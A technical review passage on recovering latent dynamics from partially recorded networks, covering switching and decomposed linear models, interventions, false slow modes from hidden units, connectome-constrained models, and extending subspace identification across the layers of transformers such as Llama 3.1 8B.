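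In a linear system, the starting points that lead to a given limit set form a closed set, one that contains its own boundary. If a continuous map into such a system kept several limit sets apart, it would divide the original region into several closed pieces that don't overlap, which is impossible if the region is connected. In a system with two wells, the points on the ridge between them belong to neither well's basin, and a continuous linear description can't accommodate them.

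The problem appears in the equation dx/dt = x − x³, which has stable fixed points at −1 and +1 and an unstable one at 0. The function y = 1/x² − 1 satisfies the linear equation dy/dt = −2y. But y equals 0 at both stable points and 3 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, and it is infinite at x = 0. It therefore measures progress towards the nearer stable point without indicating which point that is.

Liu and colleagues apply the theorem to several textbook systems, including the Lorenz system and the two-well Duffing oscillator. They also prove a version for learned maps, which states that no continuous map that keeps two limit sets apart can fit the data exactly if the samples are dense enough and the time steps short enough. This does not rule out approximate models, since a function that changes steeply near the ridge between the wells could separate them with large errors only for the few states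 close to the ridge.

The theorem also assumes a deterministic system. If noise occasionally carries the state over the ridge, the long-run behaviour is the same from every starting point, as with the switching variable, and the switching rate appears as a slow eigenvalue. A slow eigenvalue could therefore reflect either slow decay or rare switching.

### Switching and decomposed linear models

The theorem doesn't forbid discontinuous maps. For dx/dt = x − x³, the sign of x never changes along a trajectory, so adding a label for the current well restores the missing information. A switching linear dynamical system has such a label built in. Chen, Mudrik and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems for Robust Discovery of Latent Neural Dynamics*, write it as

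x(t+1) = x(t) + F_z x(t) + b_z + noise

where z is the current regime, each regime has its own matrix F_z and offset b_z, and z changes at random with fixed probabilities. In an extension, the chance of changing regime also depends on x. A switching model can represent our first example exactly, with two regimes that set x to +1 and −1.

Its weakness is that each regime is rigid. If a network runs through the same motion at many speeds, the model must treat each speed as a separate regime and does not represent how they are related. Chen and colleagues also report that the estimated regime can switch back and forth at random in real data.

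A decomposed linear model avoids these labels by replacing F_z with a weighted sum of a few fixed matrices, where the weights can change gradually from step to step. In its original form, the model has no offset, so its dynamics are always centered on a single fixed point at the origin, and it would have trouble with two wells.

Chen and colleagues prove that adding a free offset at every step ruins the estimate, because the best fit then sets the matrix to zero and the offset to x(t+1) − x(t). This reproduces every step perfectly but leaves no dynamics for the matrix to describe. They instead split the latent state into a slow trend and a fast part, and apply the matrices only to the fast part.

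We also need to know whether the data determine a switching model uniquely. Tolle and colleagues, whose theorem on masked recordings applies to nonlinear latent models, summarise two results by Balsells-Rodas and colleagues. The first, from 2024, shows that if the map from latent state to units is piecewise linear and one-to-one, switching models with nonlinear Gaussian dynamics are unique up to a change of latent state x → Mx + c. The second, from 2026, shows that if the noise variances also differ between regimes, only the order, scale and zero point of the latent coordinates remain arbitrary. Both results use the full probability distribution of the data, so they don't apply to methods that use only covariances.

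### Why interventions help

Passive recordings have two limits that a better model cannot overcome. First, they give no information about states that the system never visits. If a network always settles in the same well, for example, its recordings give no information about the other well or the ridge between them. Second, they leave the choice of latent coordinates arbitrary, even in nonlinear models, if the noise is Gaussian with constant variance and the latent components influence one another.

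An intervention can fill both gaps, because it can push the system to a state it would not otherwise reach and can distinguish the true latent components from mixtures of them. Suppose the true components are a and b, and a rival model uses a + b and a − b. If we overwrite a and leave b alone, a no longer depends on its own past, but b still does. In the rival model, both coordinates would be partly cut off from their pasts. This rules out the rival model if we assume that an intervention must either replace a coordinate entirely or leave it alone.

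Tolle and colleagues prove this in general. If, for every pair of latent components, some intervention replaces exactly one of the two, then M can only reorder and rescale the components. They don't need to know which component each input affects, but they assume that the latent state can reach any part of the latent space in every condition, including the one without interventions.

The linear model's accuracy also depends on the size of the push. Suppose our ±1 variable comes from a system that falls almost at once into the nearer of two wells. If we set the variable to +1, its average one step later is 0.9, as the linear model predicts. If we set it to 0.3, the linear model predicts 0.27, but the true average is close to 0.9. An experimenter who used only pushes of size 1 and looked only at average responses would never find this error.

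Tolle and colleagues tested these ideas in simulations. Their model has the form

x(t+1) = m(t) ⊙ g(x(t)) + B u(t) + noise

where u(t) is the intervention and B maps it to the latent components. The vector m(t) is 0 for components that the intervention replaces and 1 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. They compared a linear g with a small neural network. Both versions had the same flexible readout from latent state to observations, so the difference was only in the dynamics.

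The first system was the FitzHugh–Nagumo model of a neuron, which has a fast voltage-like variable and a slow recovery variable. With the chosen settings, it fires repeatedly and its state follows a closed loop. A fixed random projection and a saturating function turned the two latent variables into four observations, without measurement noise. Training used 200 trials of 50 seconds each, sampled every 0.1 seconds. In 90 percent of the trials, there was a pulse every five seconds on average. Tolle and colleagues trained each version from ten random starts and tested it on 100 new trajectories, some with stronger pulses.

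They scored each model by running it from an initial state without further observations. The nonlinear version predicted both the observations and the latent states significantly better, with a latent correlation of 0.97. It recovered the loop, while the linear version produced a spiral. Both versions recovered B, so the linear model's failure was not due to a wrong estimate of where the pulses went. On a second oscillator, the Van der Pol system, the latent correlations were 0.93 for the nonlinear version and 0.55 for the linear one.

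Their other test compared three theories of how a brain makes a decision. In one, activity decays to a single resting point. In another, it accumulates evidence along a line of fixed points. In the third, it falls into one of two wells, according to

dx₁/dt = −0.6 x₁³ + 2 x₁ + 0.1

which has stable points near −1.80 and 1.85 and a ridge near −0.05. Each system had two latent dimensions, ten observations and 40 training trials of 20 seconds, with about 600 pulses of varying strength in total. The linear version correctly identified the first two systems. For the third, it merged the two wells into one fixed point and failed to reproduce trajectories on both sides of the ridge. The nonlinear version identified all three.

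The linear model was fitted to data with the same pulses, but it failed because no choice of A gives two separate stable points. The nonlinear version could represent the wells, but its latent accuracy was near chance without pulses and rose almost to the maximum as Tolle and colleagues increased the pulse rate to 0.75 per second. With the same number of pulses, varying their strength helped more than varying their timing, which fits the example of pushes to 1 and 0.3.

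Ordinary reconstruction, in which the model sees the whole recording before reproducing it, remained nearly perfect even when latent recovery failed. The accuracy of free-running predictions, however, closely tracked latent accuracy. Free-running predictions, preferably after interventions, are therefore a better test of a stitched model.

The same pattern appeared in recordings from a macaque's prefrontal cortex, with 685 stimulated and 686 unstimulated trials. The nonlinear version's advantage in free-running predictions was largest after stimulation. In the human recordings, the nonlinear version reached a correlation of 0.71 at a stimulation site left out of training, compared with 0.37 for the linear version. That site was only 3.5 millimetres from one used in training, and the test had ten trials from one patient.

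These simulated systems are far smaller than a transformer, and every observation was available throughout. The approach also requires interventions on latent components, but a transformer's owner overwrites units, and changing one unit may disturb several components without fully replacing any of them. Tolle and colleagues found that the method tolerates somewhat incomplete interventions in small simulations, but their proof doesn't cover incomplete interventions.

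Even with interventions and a flexible model, hidden variables can be recovered poorly under new conditions. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, trained models on 2,080 simulated trajectories of a classic neuron model in which three hidden gates control the flow of ions. The models received only current and voltage, under protocols that controlled one or the other. With three latent dimensions, a mapping fitted after training predicted the gates from the latent state and voltage with an R² (the fraction of variance explained) of 0.995 on familiar protocols. On new protocols, R² fell to 0.38, and reaching 0.81 required five latent dimensions.

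The learned dynamics could be wrong even when the gates were read accurately. With voltage controlled, the R² for the fastest gate exceeded 0.99, but its rate of change under the learned model agreed poorly with the true equation. This is partly because an error e in a gate with time constant τ contributes an error of e/τ to its rate of change. An error of 0.01 therefore contributes 0.1 per millisecond when the time constant is 0.1 milliseconds, a hundred times more than when it is 10 milliseconds.

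## False slow modes in partly observed networks

A linear model can get the mechanism wrong even when the network is linear, if some units are never recorded. Fitting then attributes the influence of the missing units to the recorded ones. This often produces a false slow mode, a pattern of activity that seems to sustain itself for a long time. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*.

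### Two circuits that do the same job

Their main example is a circuit that keeps a running total of an input signal. They built it in two ways, each with 500 neurons that follow

τ dz/dt = −z + Jz + bu

Here z lists the neurons' activity, J holds the connection weights, u is the input and b sets how strongly the input reaches each neuron. Without connections, a neuron's activity would decay with time constant τ. Along an eigenvector of J with real eigenvalue λ, the time constant is τ/(1 − λ), so in this notation activity decays slowly when λ is near 1, and the connections add no persistence when λ is zero.

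The first circuit, a line attractor, stores the total in a single pattern of activity that excites itself. One eigenvalue of J is 0.999 and the others are 0.2, so this pattern has a time constant of 1,000τ. The second circuit is a feedforward chain whose eigenvalues are all zero, so no pattern in it sustains itself. Each pattern passes its activity to the next and then decays, and the signal lasts because it takes a long time to travel down the chain. Every pattern also feeds the last one directly, which keeps the overall activity close to low-dimensional.

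Qian and colleagues recorded 25 neurons (5 percent) from each circuit for 50τ, then fitted a five-dimensional latent linear model to each recording, giving it the true input signal. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well. To classify them, they used a "line attractor score" from earlier work on mouse brains, log₂(τ₁/τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the longest and second-longest time constants. A score above 1 usually counts as an approximate line attractor. Both models scored above 6, so the slowest mode in each lasted more than 64 times as long as the next. The true scores are about 9.6 for the line attractor and 0 for the chain, so the chain was misclassified as a line attractor.

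The five-dimensional model was unlikely to recover the chain's dynamics. A chain of five stages can hold a signal for only about 5τ, so a model this small needs a large eigenvalue to reproduce longer memories.

### How hidden units create a slow mode

To study the error mathematically, Qian and colleagues replaced the input with independent noise of equal strength in every neuron and assumed an endless recording. The model now has one dimension per observed neuron, and regularised least squares estimates the connections between them. Let B be the true weight matrix, S the covariance matrix of all the neurons, P the matrix that selects the observed ones and ρ the strength of the regularisation. The estimate is

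Â = P B S Pᵀ (P S Pᵀ + ρI)⁻¹

If ρ is close to zero, we can split B and S into blocks for observed (o) and hidden (h) neurons and get

Â = B_oo + B_oh S_ho S_oo⁻¹

The first term is the true answer for the observed neurons, and the second is the error. S_ho S_oo⁻¹ maps the observed activity to the best linear guess of the hidden activity, so the hidden neurons' contribution appears as extra connections among the observed ones. In their presentation of the work, Qian and colleagues describe the result as a spurious autapse, a nonexistent connection from a neuron to itself.

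A chain with two stages is enough to produce one. Let

a(t+1) = 0.5 a(t) + w(t)

b(t+1) = 0.5 b(t) + a(t)

where w is noise with variance 1, and suppose we record only b. Each stage keeps half its value per step, which is a time constant of about 1.4 steps. In the steady state b has variance 80/27, and its covariance with a is 8/9. The formula gives 0.5 + (8/9)/(80/27) = 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, which is also the lag-1 autocorrelation of b. A one-dimensional model therefore reports a time constant of about 4.5 steps, three times too long. The extra 0.3 comes from a, which tends to be high when b is high.

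The error grows quickly with the length of the chain. If we add stages of the same kind and still record only the last, the apparent time constant is 10.5 steps for three stages and 18.3 for four. Qian and colleagues prove that when a fixed number of neurons are observed at the end of their own chain, the largest estimated eigenvalue approaches 1 as the chain gets longer, while the others approach 0. For a single observed neuron at the end of a chain of D neurons, their approximation for S implies an apparent time constant of about 2√(D/π) τ, or 25τ when D is 500.

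### Why symmetric networks are safer

In a symmetric network, any two neurons influence each other equally. With equal noise in every neuron, and in suitable units, S is then (I − B)⁻¹, so BS = S − I. Substituting this into the formula with ρ = 0 gives

Â = I − S_oo⁻¹

The largest eigenvalue of S is 1/(1 − λ₁), where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of B. Because S_oo is a block of S, its largest eigenvalue cannot exceed this value, so no eigenvalue of Â can exceed λ₁. Hiding neurons therefore cannot create a mode slower than the slowest real one. Qian and colleagues prove the same limit on the real parts of the eigenvalues for every normal matrix (one whose eigenvectors are orthogonal).

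In a symmetric network with equal noise, a pattern of activity has a large variance only if it decays slowly. In a non-normal network, a pattern can also have a large variance because other patterns feed it. If those other patterns are mostly unobserved, the two cases look alike.

In symmetric networks, however, the estimated time constant of a real slow mode can be far too short. For a line attractor with λ₁ = 0.999 and 5 percent of the neurons observed, the estimated eigenvalue is typically about 0.98. This small error in the eigenvalue reduces the estimated time constant from 1,000τ to about 50τ. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) describes a related difficulty in a simulation with a million neurons, where reconstructing slow latent variables accurately required recording several percent of the neurons. Recording a few hundred to a few thousand was not enough.

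The guarantee also depends on equal noise across units. For example, if two units each keep half of their own value at each step and receive 0.2 of the other's, the eigenvalues are 0.7 and 0.3. If noise enters only the first unit and we record only the second, the recorded unit's lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.83. This implies a time constant of 5.2 steps, but the network's slowest mode has a time constant of 2.8. Text is unlikely to excite all of a transformer's units equally, so symmetry alone would not rule out false slow modes in a transformer.

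### Too few dimensions

We can recover the two-stage chain from b alone if we allow the model two dimensions. The autocorrelation of b is 0.8, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.2125 at lags 1 to 4. The Hankel matrix H has the rows

(0.8, 0.55) and (0.55, 0.35)

and the copy shifted by one lag, H⁺, has the rows

(0.55, 0.35) and (0.35, 0.2125)

The equation det(H⁺ − λH) = 0 simplifies to λ² − λ + 0.25 = 0, whose roots are both 0.5. Both eigenvalues are correct, even though we never observe a, because the history of b contains enough information about it. The false slow mode therefore came from using too low an order as well as from the hidden unit.

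The singular values of H are 1.17 and 0.019. As in the earlier one-unit example, the gap between them wrongly suggests that the dynamics are one-dimensional. A one-dimensional fit to lags 1 and 2, which omits lag zero as subspace identification does, gives an eigenvalue of 0.69, or a time constant of 2.7 steps. This is more accurate than 4.5 steps but still almost twice the true value.

A more useful check is to calculate a time constant from each lag separately. For a single decaying mode without measurement noise, the time constant is the same at every lag. For b, it is 4.5 steps at lag 1, 3.3 at lag 2 and 2.6 at lag 4, which shows that one dimension is not enough.

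Recording every neuron doesn't prevent false slow modes if the model has too few dimensions. Qian and colleagues also fitted models with two to six latent dimensions to all 500 neurons of their chain. They point out that the standard rule, which picks the fewest dimensions that explain enough of the variance, would select at most two and lead to the same false line attractor.

For long chains, though, finding the correct order may take more data than anyone has. Going from two stages to three raises the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values of the Hankel matrix from about 60 to about 5,000, which makes the matrix severely ill-conditioned. Even if an algorithm chooses the right order, small errors in A can have large effects. In a ten-stage chain where every stage has the eigenvalue 0.5 and feeds the next with weight 1, a false connection of just 0.001 from the last stage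 back to the first raises the largest eigenvalue of the estimated A from 0.5 to 1.001, making the model unstable. A false slow mode can thus come from too few dimensions or from noise in a model that has enough of them.

Qian and colleagues also tried delayed copies of the recordings and report that these did not appear to distinguish their two circuits. But they examined only the top two principal components and used windows no longer than about 4τ. A Hankel method with more dimensions and longer lags might do better, at least with plenty of data.

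### Low-rank and nonlinear networks

Some low-rank networks have the same problem as long chains. Many neuroscientists use low-rank networks to model the cortex. The weight matrix of such a network is B = MNᵀ, where M and N have only r columns each. Qian and colleagues chose columns that are all orthogonal to one another, so that activity in the N patterns drives the M patterns and the M patterns drive nothing. The network is then equivalent to r parallel two-stage chains, spread over all the neurons. Every eigenvalue of B is zero, but if the connections are strong, most of the variance lies in r dimensions, so a latent model would seem ideal for such data.

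They prove that for a network of rank r, with strong enough connections and unlimited data, the estimate has r eigenvalues near 1. In finite simulations with 5 percent of the neurons visible, it had r − 1 eigenvalues near 1, so a network of rank 2 looked like a line attractor and one of rank 3 like a plane attractor. The models still reproduced the recorded activity almost perfectly.

The formula also shows that the error shrinks as more neurons are observed. For a rank-1 network of 500 neurons with one of the connection strengths that Qian and colleagues used, and assuming the visible parts of M and N stay orthogonal, the slowest apparent time constant is about 34τ when 5 percent of the neurons are visible and 3τ when half are. It reaches the true value, τ, only when all of them are visible.

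In nonlinear networks, the false modes can become false attractors. Qian and colleagues replaced Bz with B tanh(z), which limits how strongly any neuron can drive the others. In a linear model, an eigenvalue above 1 would make activity grow forever, so fitting stable recordings doesn't produce such an eigenvalue. The tanh eventually stops this growth, so an eigenvalue above 1 can instead produce a permanent oscillation or new resting states.

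A least-squares method, fitted to 10 percent of the neurons in a rank-2 network, produced a permanent oscillation that the true network doesn't have. Three other common fitting methods also gave the wrong attractors when 5 or 10 percent of the neurons were visible. In rank-3 networks, the fitted models could have false stable fixed points or miss real ones. Linear models make a different error in bistable systems, where they merge two real resting states into one.

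Adding 200 hidden units to one of the models didn't remove the error in a test with less structured non-normal connections. A larger model can represent the right mechanism, but training doesn't necessarily produce it. These simulations, which Qian and colleagues present as proofs of concept, don't show how often such errors occur in practice.

### How many units have to be visible

A recent benchmark measures how the error changes as more neurons become visible. Müller, Hennig and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Geometric Assumptions in Active Learning for Non-Normal Neural Dynamics*, simulated linear systems with three latent dimensions spread across 100 neurons. The eigenvalues were always 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, in the same notation as above. Only the connections between the latent dimensions varied. They measured non-normality by

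‖AAᵀ − AᵀA‖ / ‖AAᵀ‖

which is zero for a normal matrix and at most √2. The three systems scored 0, 0.14 and 1.04. In the last one the eigenvectors were only one or two degrees from the first, which requires a feedforward weight of about 5.7, far larger than the eigenvalues.

They used stimulation rather than passive recordings. Each run had 1,000 pulses, each followed by 300 steps for the activity to die away, for a total of 300,000 steps. They fitted a one-step linear model to randomly chosen sets of 10 to 99 neurons and stimulated only the neurons in the set.

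The error in the estimated latent matrix fell roughly linearly as the fraction of neurons observed rose. The estimate of non-normality was too low when fewer than about half of the neurons were visible and too high when more than half were. It approached the true value only when nearly all of them were visible.

To find out why, Müller and colleagues ran further tests in which they hid one direction of activity and varied its angle to the middle eigenvector. The estimate was nearly right when the remaining measurements captured that eigenvector fully. It was too high when they captured it partly, at 45 degrees, and too low when they missed it completely. The two-stage chain helps explain the low estimates, because a model that contains only b has a 1 × 1 matrix, which is always normal.

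These results agree with those of Qian and colleagues for small samples, but they also show that recording most of a network can make it look more non-normal than it is. The benchmark was easier than a real analysis in one way, because Müller and colleagues evaluated each fit using the true latent directions, which an analyst would have to estimate from real data. Müller and colleagues also tested a nonlinear version with rectified units. In the strongly non-normal case, no linear model predicted the activity well, even when every neuron was recorded.

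In the strongly non-normal linear system with all neurons visible, 19 trials with pulses along the estimated left eigenvectors, the directions that best drive each mode, gave the same accuracy as 1,000 pulses to random neurons.

Stitching has an advantage over both sets of experiments because units hidden in one recording can appear in another. If every pair of units appears together in some recording, as Simeon's method requires, the term for hidden neurons vanishes from the formula. The remaining problems are mostly sampling error and ill-conditioning, along with bias from nonlinearity and from inputs that correlate with the activity. Measurement noise shrinks the estimated weights towards zero, which counteracts false slow modes. But stitching can't help with units that no recording includes, and it doesn't prevent an analyst from choosing too few latent dimensions.

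### When the connections are known

Knowing the connections removes much of the ambiguity. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) simulated a network and assumed that its complete wiring diagram was known but each neuron's own properties, such as its gain, were not. They trained a second network with the same wiring to match a few recorded neurons from the first, then checked its predictions for the rest. The networks they tested included models of two fly circuits, one for movement in larvae and one for the adult's sense of direction.

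The second network predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance, but its predictions failed without the wiring diagram. The number of recorded neurons it needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not on the size of the network. A related preprint, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, reports that the wiring diagram is often not enough without some recordings. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) shows that the approach also works on a real nervous system.

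Even a partial wiring diagram can be useful. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used a simulated zebrafish whose circuit they knew completely. They recorded all 36 units under four kinds of visual motion and had a language model write and refine candidate models using data from three of the four conditions. The best model found without wiring constraints predicted those three better than standard forecasting methods, but it failed on the fourth and had the wrong connections. When the search was given which connections exist, but not their strengths, it recovered their signs and approximate strengths.

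The models also needed the sensory input. Without it, even the true circuit equations predicted activity less accurately than an average of past activity did, because the simulated activity decayed to rest. For a language model, the corresponding input is the text.

The owner of an artificial network usually knows every weight and bias exactly. If a log contains the full vector at layer 16 for every token, the owner can compute all later activations by running the remaining layers, without statistical inference. The owner can also calculate how changing any unit affects the others, and so check directly whether a slow mode is real.

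An outside party with only the logs can't do this, but if it knows the network is an ordinary transformer, it knows part of the wiring. For a fixed text, the layer 16 vector at one token depends on lower layers at that token and earlier ones, but never on layer 16 at an earlier token. Suppose someone fits a linear model to how layer 16 changes from token to token and finds an eigenvalue of 0.9. The model predicts that if we overwrite layer 16 at one token, 90 percent of the change along the corresponding eigenvector will remain at the next token. In fact none of it will, unless the network is generating its own text and the change alters the words it produces. The persistence in the recording is real, but it comes from the text and the lower layers.

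## Measurements across the layers of transformers

If we overwrite part of a token's vector at layer 16, layer 17 receives the change directly. Measuring across layers therefore avoids the false persistence that appears between tokens. But the standard method of subspace identification does not work across layers, because each layer has its own weights, a forward pass through Llama 3.1 8B gives at most 64 steps, and attention brings in information from other tokens at every layer.

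### One matrix for each layer

A single forward pass is not enough to fit a different A at every layer. *Time varying regression with hidden linear dynamics* (2021) points out that if all the matrices are unknown and change at every step, one trajectory gives only one data point per step, which makes identification impossible. Restarting the system many times makes it possible to recover every matrix. For a transformer, a restart is just another prompt. The model becomes

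x(ℓ+1) = A_ℓ x(ℓ) + w(ℓ)

y(ℓ) = C_ℓ x(ℓ) + v(ℓ)

where ℓ counts layers. Let Λ(m, ℓ) be the covariance, across prompts, between all the units at layer m and all the units at a lower layer ℓ. If Π_ℓ is the covariance of the latent state at layer ℓ, then

Λ(m, ℓ) = C_m A_(m−1) ⋯ A_ℓ Π_ℓ C_ℓᵀ

The lag alone no longer identifies a covariance. Layers 3 and 5 are two steps apart, and so are layers 20 and 22, but the covariances for the two pairs involve different matrices.

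We therefore build one Hankel-like matrix H_ℓ for each layer. Its rows cover layer ℓ and a few layers above it, and its columns cover a few layers below. It factors as O_ℓ Q_ℓ as before, but O_ℓ now stacks C_ℓ, C_(ℓ+1) A_ℓ, C_(ℓ+2) A_(ℓ+1) A_ℓ and so on. A singular value decomposition of H_ℓ gives O_ℓ, and another of H_(ℓ+1) gives O_(ℓ+1). Removing the first block row of O_ℓ leaves O_(ℓ+1), without its last block row, times A_ℓ, so we can solve for A_ℓ by least squares.

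Engineers call this the time-varying eigensystem realization algorithm. *A Separation-based Approach to Data-based Control for Large-Scale Partially Observed Systems* (2017) summarises the algorithm as filling the matrices with measured responses to known inputs. Replacing those responses with covariances across prompts is the same substitution that earlier let Ho and Kalman's method work on systems that nobody can disturb.

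Each decomposition picks its own latent coordinates, so the estimate is M_(ℓ+1) A_ℓ M_ℓ⁻¹ rather than A_ℓ, with a different arbitrary M at each layer. Mohamed, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-State Based Approach to Linear Time Varying System Identification and Control*, note that the algorithm needs an extra step to correct for this. *The impact of modeling approaches on controlling safety-critical, highly perturbed systems* (2025) describes that step as a final transformation to a common reference frame. Without it, the eigenvalues of the estimate are not meaningful, because if A_ℓ is invertible, choosing M_(ℓ+1) = M_ℓ A_ℓ⁻¹ makes the estimate the identity matrix whatever the layer does.

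The residual stream may give the layers a common frame. Each layer adds to the same vector, so unit 17 at layer 5 is in some sense still unit 17 at layer 6. If the same C applies at every layer and has rank n, M must also be the same. In their 2025 study of Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts found that a typical unit's activation had a correlation above 0.8 with its own value one step later, even in the earliest layers, and that this correlation rose with depth. This is encouraging, but the correlation would also be 0.8 if each step added an unrelated amount with 56 percent of the unit's variance.

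Even in a common frame, the eigenvalues of separate layers don't determine what the whole stack does. Suppose one layer's matrix has the rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), and the next layer's has the rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5). Every eigenvalue of both matrices is 0.5, so applying either one repeatedly would eventually shrink any signal toward zero, but their product has an eigenvalue of about 4.5. A time constant therefore has no clear meaning across depth, and spectral recovery would have to target something else, such as the gains of the products of these matrices.

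Mohamed and colleagues regress each step's outputs on the outputs and inputs of the previous q steps and use that recent history as the state, which avoids both the decomposition and the alignment. The recent outputs must determine the latent state, and there must be more runs than q times the combined number of outputs and inputs. With no inputs, this means more than 4,096 prompts for a full layer of 4,096 units with q = 1, and more than 128 for 64 fixed random sums of the units with q = 2.

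*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) describes a study in which Fu and colleagues applied this type of regression to complete recordings. They fitted a linear map between consecutive layers by least squares, and the map explained only about 62 percent of the outputs of the deeper layers.

### Attention as an input

Some of the trouble comes from attention. Suppose a component halves at every layer, while attention adds an amount c that differs between prompts but is the same at each layer:

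a(ℓ+1) = 0.5 a(ℓ) + c

After several layers, a settles at 2c in each prompt and stops changing, so a regression across prompts gives A = 1. But if we pushed a away from 2c, each layer would halve the remaining displacement. Real attention outputs vary across layers, but they draw on the same earlier tokens, so they are probably correlated. This correlation violates the assumption in the derivation above that w is unrelated to the current state.

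The obvious remedy is to record the attention output and treat it as a measured input, as Dhor and Chen (2026) do in *Intrinsic Structure* for GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base. They describe a token's state by its leading principal components and random nonlinear functions, reduce the attention output to 64 numbers, and fit a separate matrix at each layer they analyse. When they used one pooled matrix for all those layers, it predicted held-out transitions 39, 22 and 16 percent worse in the three models, respectively. The layers therefore differ, but not so much that a shared matrix is useless. Pooling worsened predictions most in the smallest model, but the models come from three different families, so size may not be the reason.

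Treating attention as an outside input is still a convention, because the token's own state helps determine what it attends to. The state explained 8, 22 and 16 percent of the variance in the attention outputs of the three models. When Dhor and Chen removed this explained part before fitting, the eigenvalues moved 5 to 9 times as much as they differed between two halves of the same data. Two reasonable treatments of attention thus give clearly different spectra from the same recording, even when it includes every unit, which is a serious problem for spectral recovery.

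The amount of data needed also varied between models. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the difference between the spectra from two halves of the data fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples, as the paper's theorem predicts. In GPT-2 small it fell more slowly, so halving the difference would take about 11 times as many samples, rather than four times as many.

### When each prompt records only some units

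All these measurements come from fully recorded networks, so the effect of hiding units has to be derived mathematically. If A is fixed, recordings of two units at any two moments s steps apart help estimate their covariance at lag s. If A differs at each layer, the covariance between unit 5 at layer 10 and unit 9 at layer 12 can be estimated only from prompts where both units were recorded at those layers. Each combination of unit and layer then behaves like a separate unit, and Llama 3.1 8B has 131,072 such combinations.

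S3ID's loss extends to this case if we sum over pairs of layers instead of lags:

L = ½ Σ_(m>ℓ) Σ_ij [(C_m A_(m−1) ⋯ A_ℓ Π_ℓ C_ℓᵀ)_ij − Λ̂(m, ℓ)_ij]²

The inner sum again covers only pairs that were recorded together on enough prompts. The extension is straightforward, but there seems to be no published test of it.

Shared units can still align two recordings, and data from other layers still helps. A shared unit gives at most one equation per layer at which both recordings contain it, so with 100 latent dimensions and 32 layers, alignment requires at least four shared units. In practice it would require far more, because the residual stream changes gradually and neighbouring layers give nearly the same equation.

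The residual stream also violates subspace identification's assumption that activity private to one unit is measurement noise, uncorrelated from one step to the next. The skip connection (the path that carries the old vector past each block) passes this private activity on to later layers, so it appears in the unit's covariance with itself across layers and looks like another latent component. S3ID can ignore any covariance entry, so a sensible precaution would be to leave out every unit's covariance with itself, though this would not remove activity that only a few units share.

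Logs that two parties have split at layer 16, as in the earlier example, need separate treatment. With a fixed A, both logs would help to estimate the same matrix. With a separate A for each layer, they have only the state at layer 16 in common. If that state contains everything that layers 8 and 24 share, and both parties used similar prompts, the missing covariance is

Λ(24, 8) = Λ(24, 16) Λ(16, 16)⁻¹ Λ(16, 8)

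which is simply two regressions in a row. Attention makes this inexact. The layer 16 vectors of earlier tokens come from the same text as this token's layer 8 vector, and they can influence its layer 24 vector without passing through its own layer 16. Neither log reveals the size of the error. Adding the earlier tokens' layer 16 vectors, or some summary of them, to the overlap should reduce it.

### Linear models fitted by intervention

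The most accurate linear models of how activations change across layers come from perturbing the network. In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) take a prompt, hold every token except the last at its recorded values, and calculate how a small change in the last token's vector at one layer changes that token's vector at the next. At each layer, they also find a direction that separates two kinds of text, such as toxic and harmless comments. They express the layer-to-layer changes as 32 × 32 matrices, using 32 coordinates that include this direction. Multiplying the matrices from layer k to the top predicts how much a push along the direction at layer k will shift the final score.

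The predictions were tested by perturbing the real network at each layer on separate prompts for ten classification tasks. The mean rank correlation between predicted and measured effects across layers was about 0.77 for GPT-2, 0.81 for GPT-2-medium and 0.995 for GPT-2-large. Spreading a perturbation over the layers in proportion to the predicted effects also reached a target shift with less energy than perturbing every layer equally, which often needed two to five times as much.

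These results give little evidence about what one could learn from logs. Nettasinghe and Joseph call their model deliberately local, since it describes small changes around one prompt, and building it requires access to the network. The GPT-2 models date from 2019 and are tiny by current standards. The apparent improvement with size is based on three models from one family, and nearly all of it comes between the second and the third. A correlation also doesn't measure whether the predicted effects have the right magnitude.

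The design of the pushes makes the figure of 32 dimensions less remarkable. In a linear model, pushing along one fixed direction at a given layer produces only one pattern of change in any later layer, so all the pushes together span no more directions than the network has layers (12, 24 and 36 for the three networks). For a single prompt, 32 coordinates could therefore represent every push exactly in the two smaller networks, however complicated the rest of their activity. Something else must explain the weaker results in those two networks. One possibility is that the coordinates come from an average over 128 prompts and may not suit each prompt equally well.

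### Non-normal layers and the loss of rank

In their 2026 study, Fernando and Guitchounts calculated the exact Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B for 1,000 short texts. They measure non-normality by

√(‖J‖² − Σ|λ|²) / ‖J‖

where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian and the λ are its eigenvalues. This is zero for a normal matrix and close to 1 when the eigenvalues account for little of the matrix. In Llama it fell from 0.91 in the early layers to 0.47 in the late ones, and the other two models showed a similar gradient. For comparison, a large matrix of independent Gaussian numbers scores about 0.71. The two-stage chain that earlier produced a time constant three times too long scores 0.82.

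The late layers look closer to symmetric mainly because the skip connection dominates them. Each block's own contribution is strongly non-normal at every depth. Training produces much of the difference between layers, since nearly all the layers of OLMo were close to symmetric at random initialisation.

About 98 percent of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, which Fernando and Guitchounts interpret as rotation. A random real matrix with 4,096 rows would have about 99 percent, so this percentage is not evidence of learned rotations. They reported in 2025 that each unit makes about 11 loops when its activation is plotted against its gradient across layers. This is also weak evidence, because any fluctuating quantity will circle in such a plot, rising while its gradient is positive and falling while it is negative.

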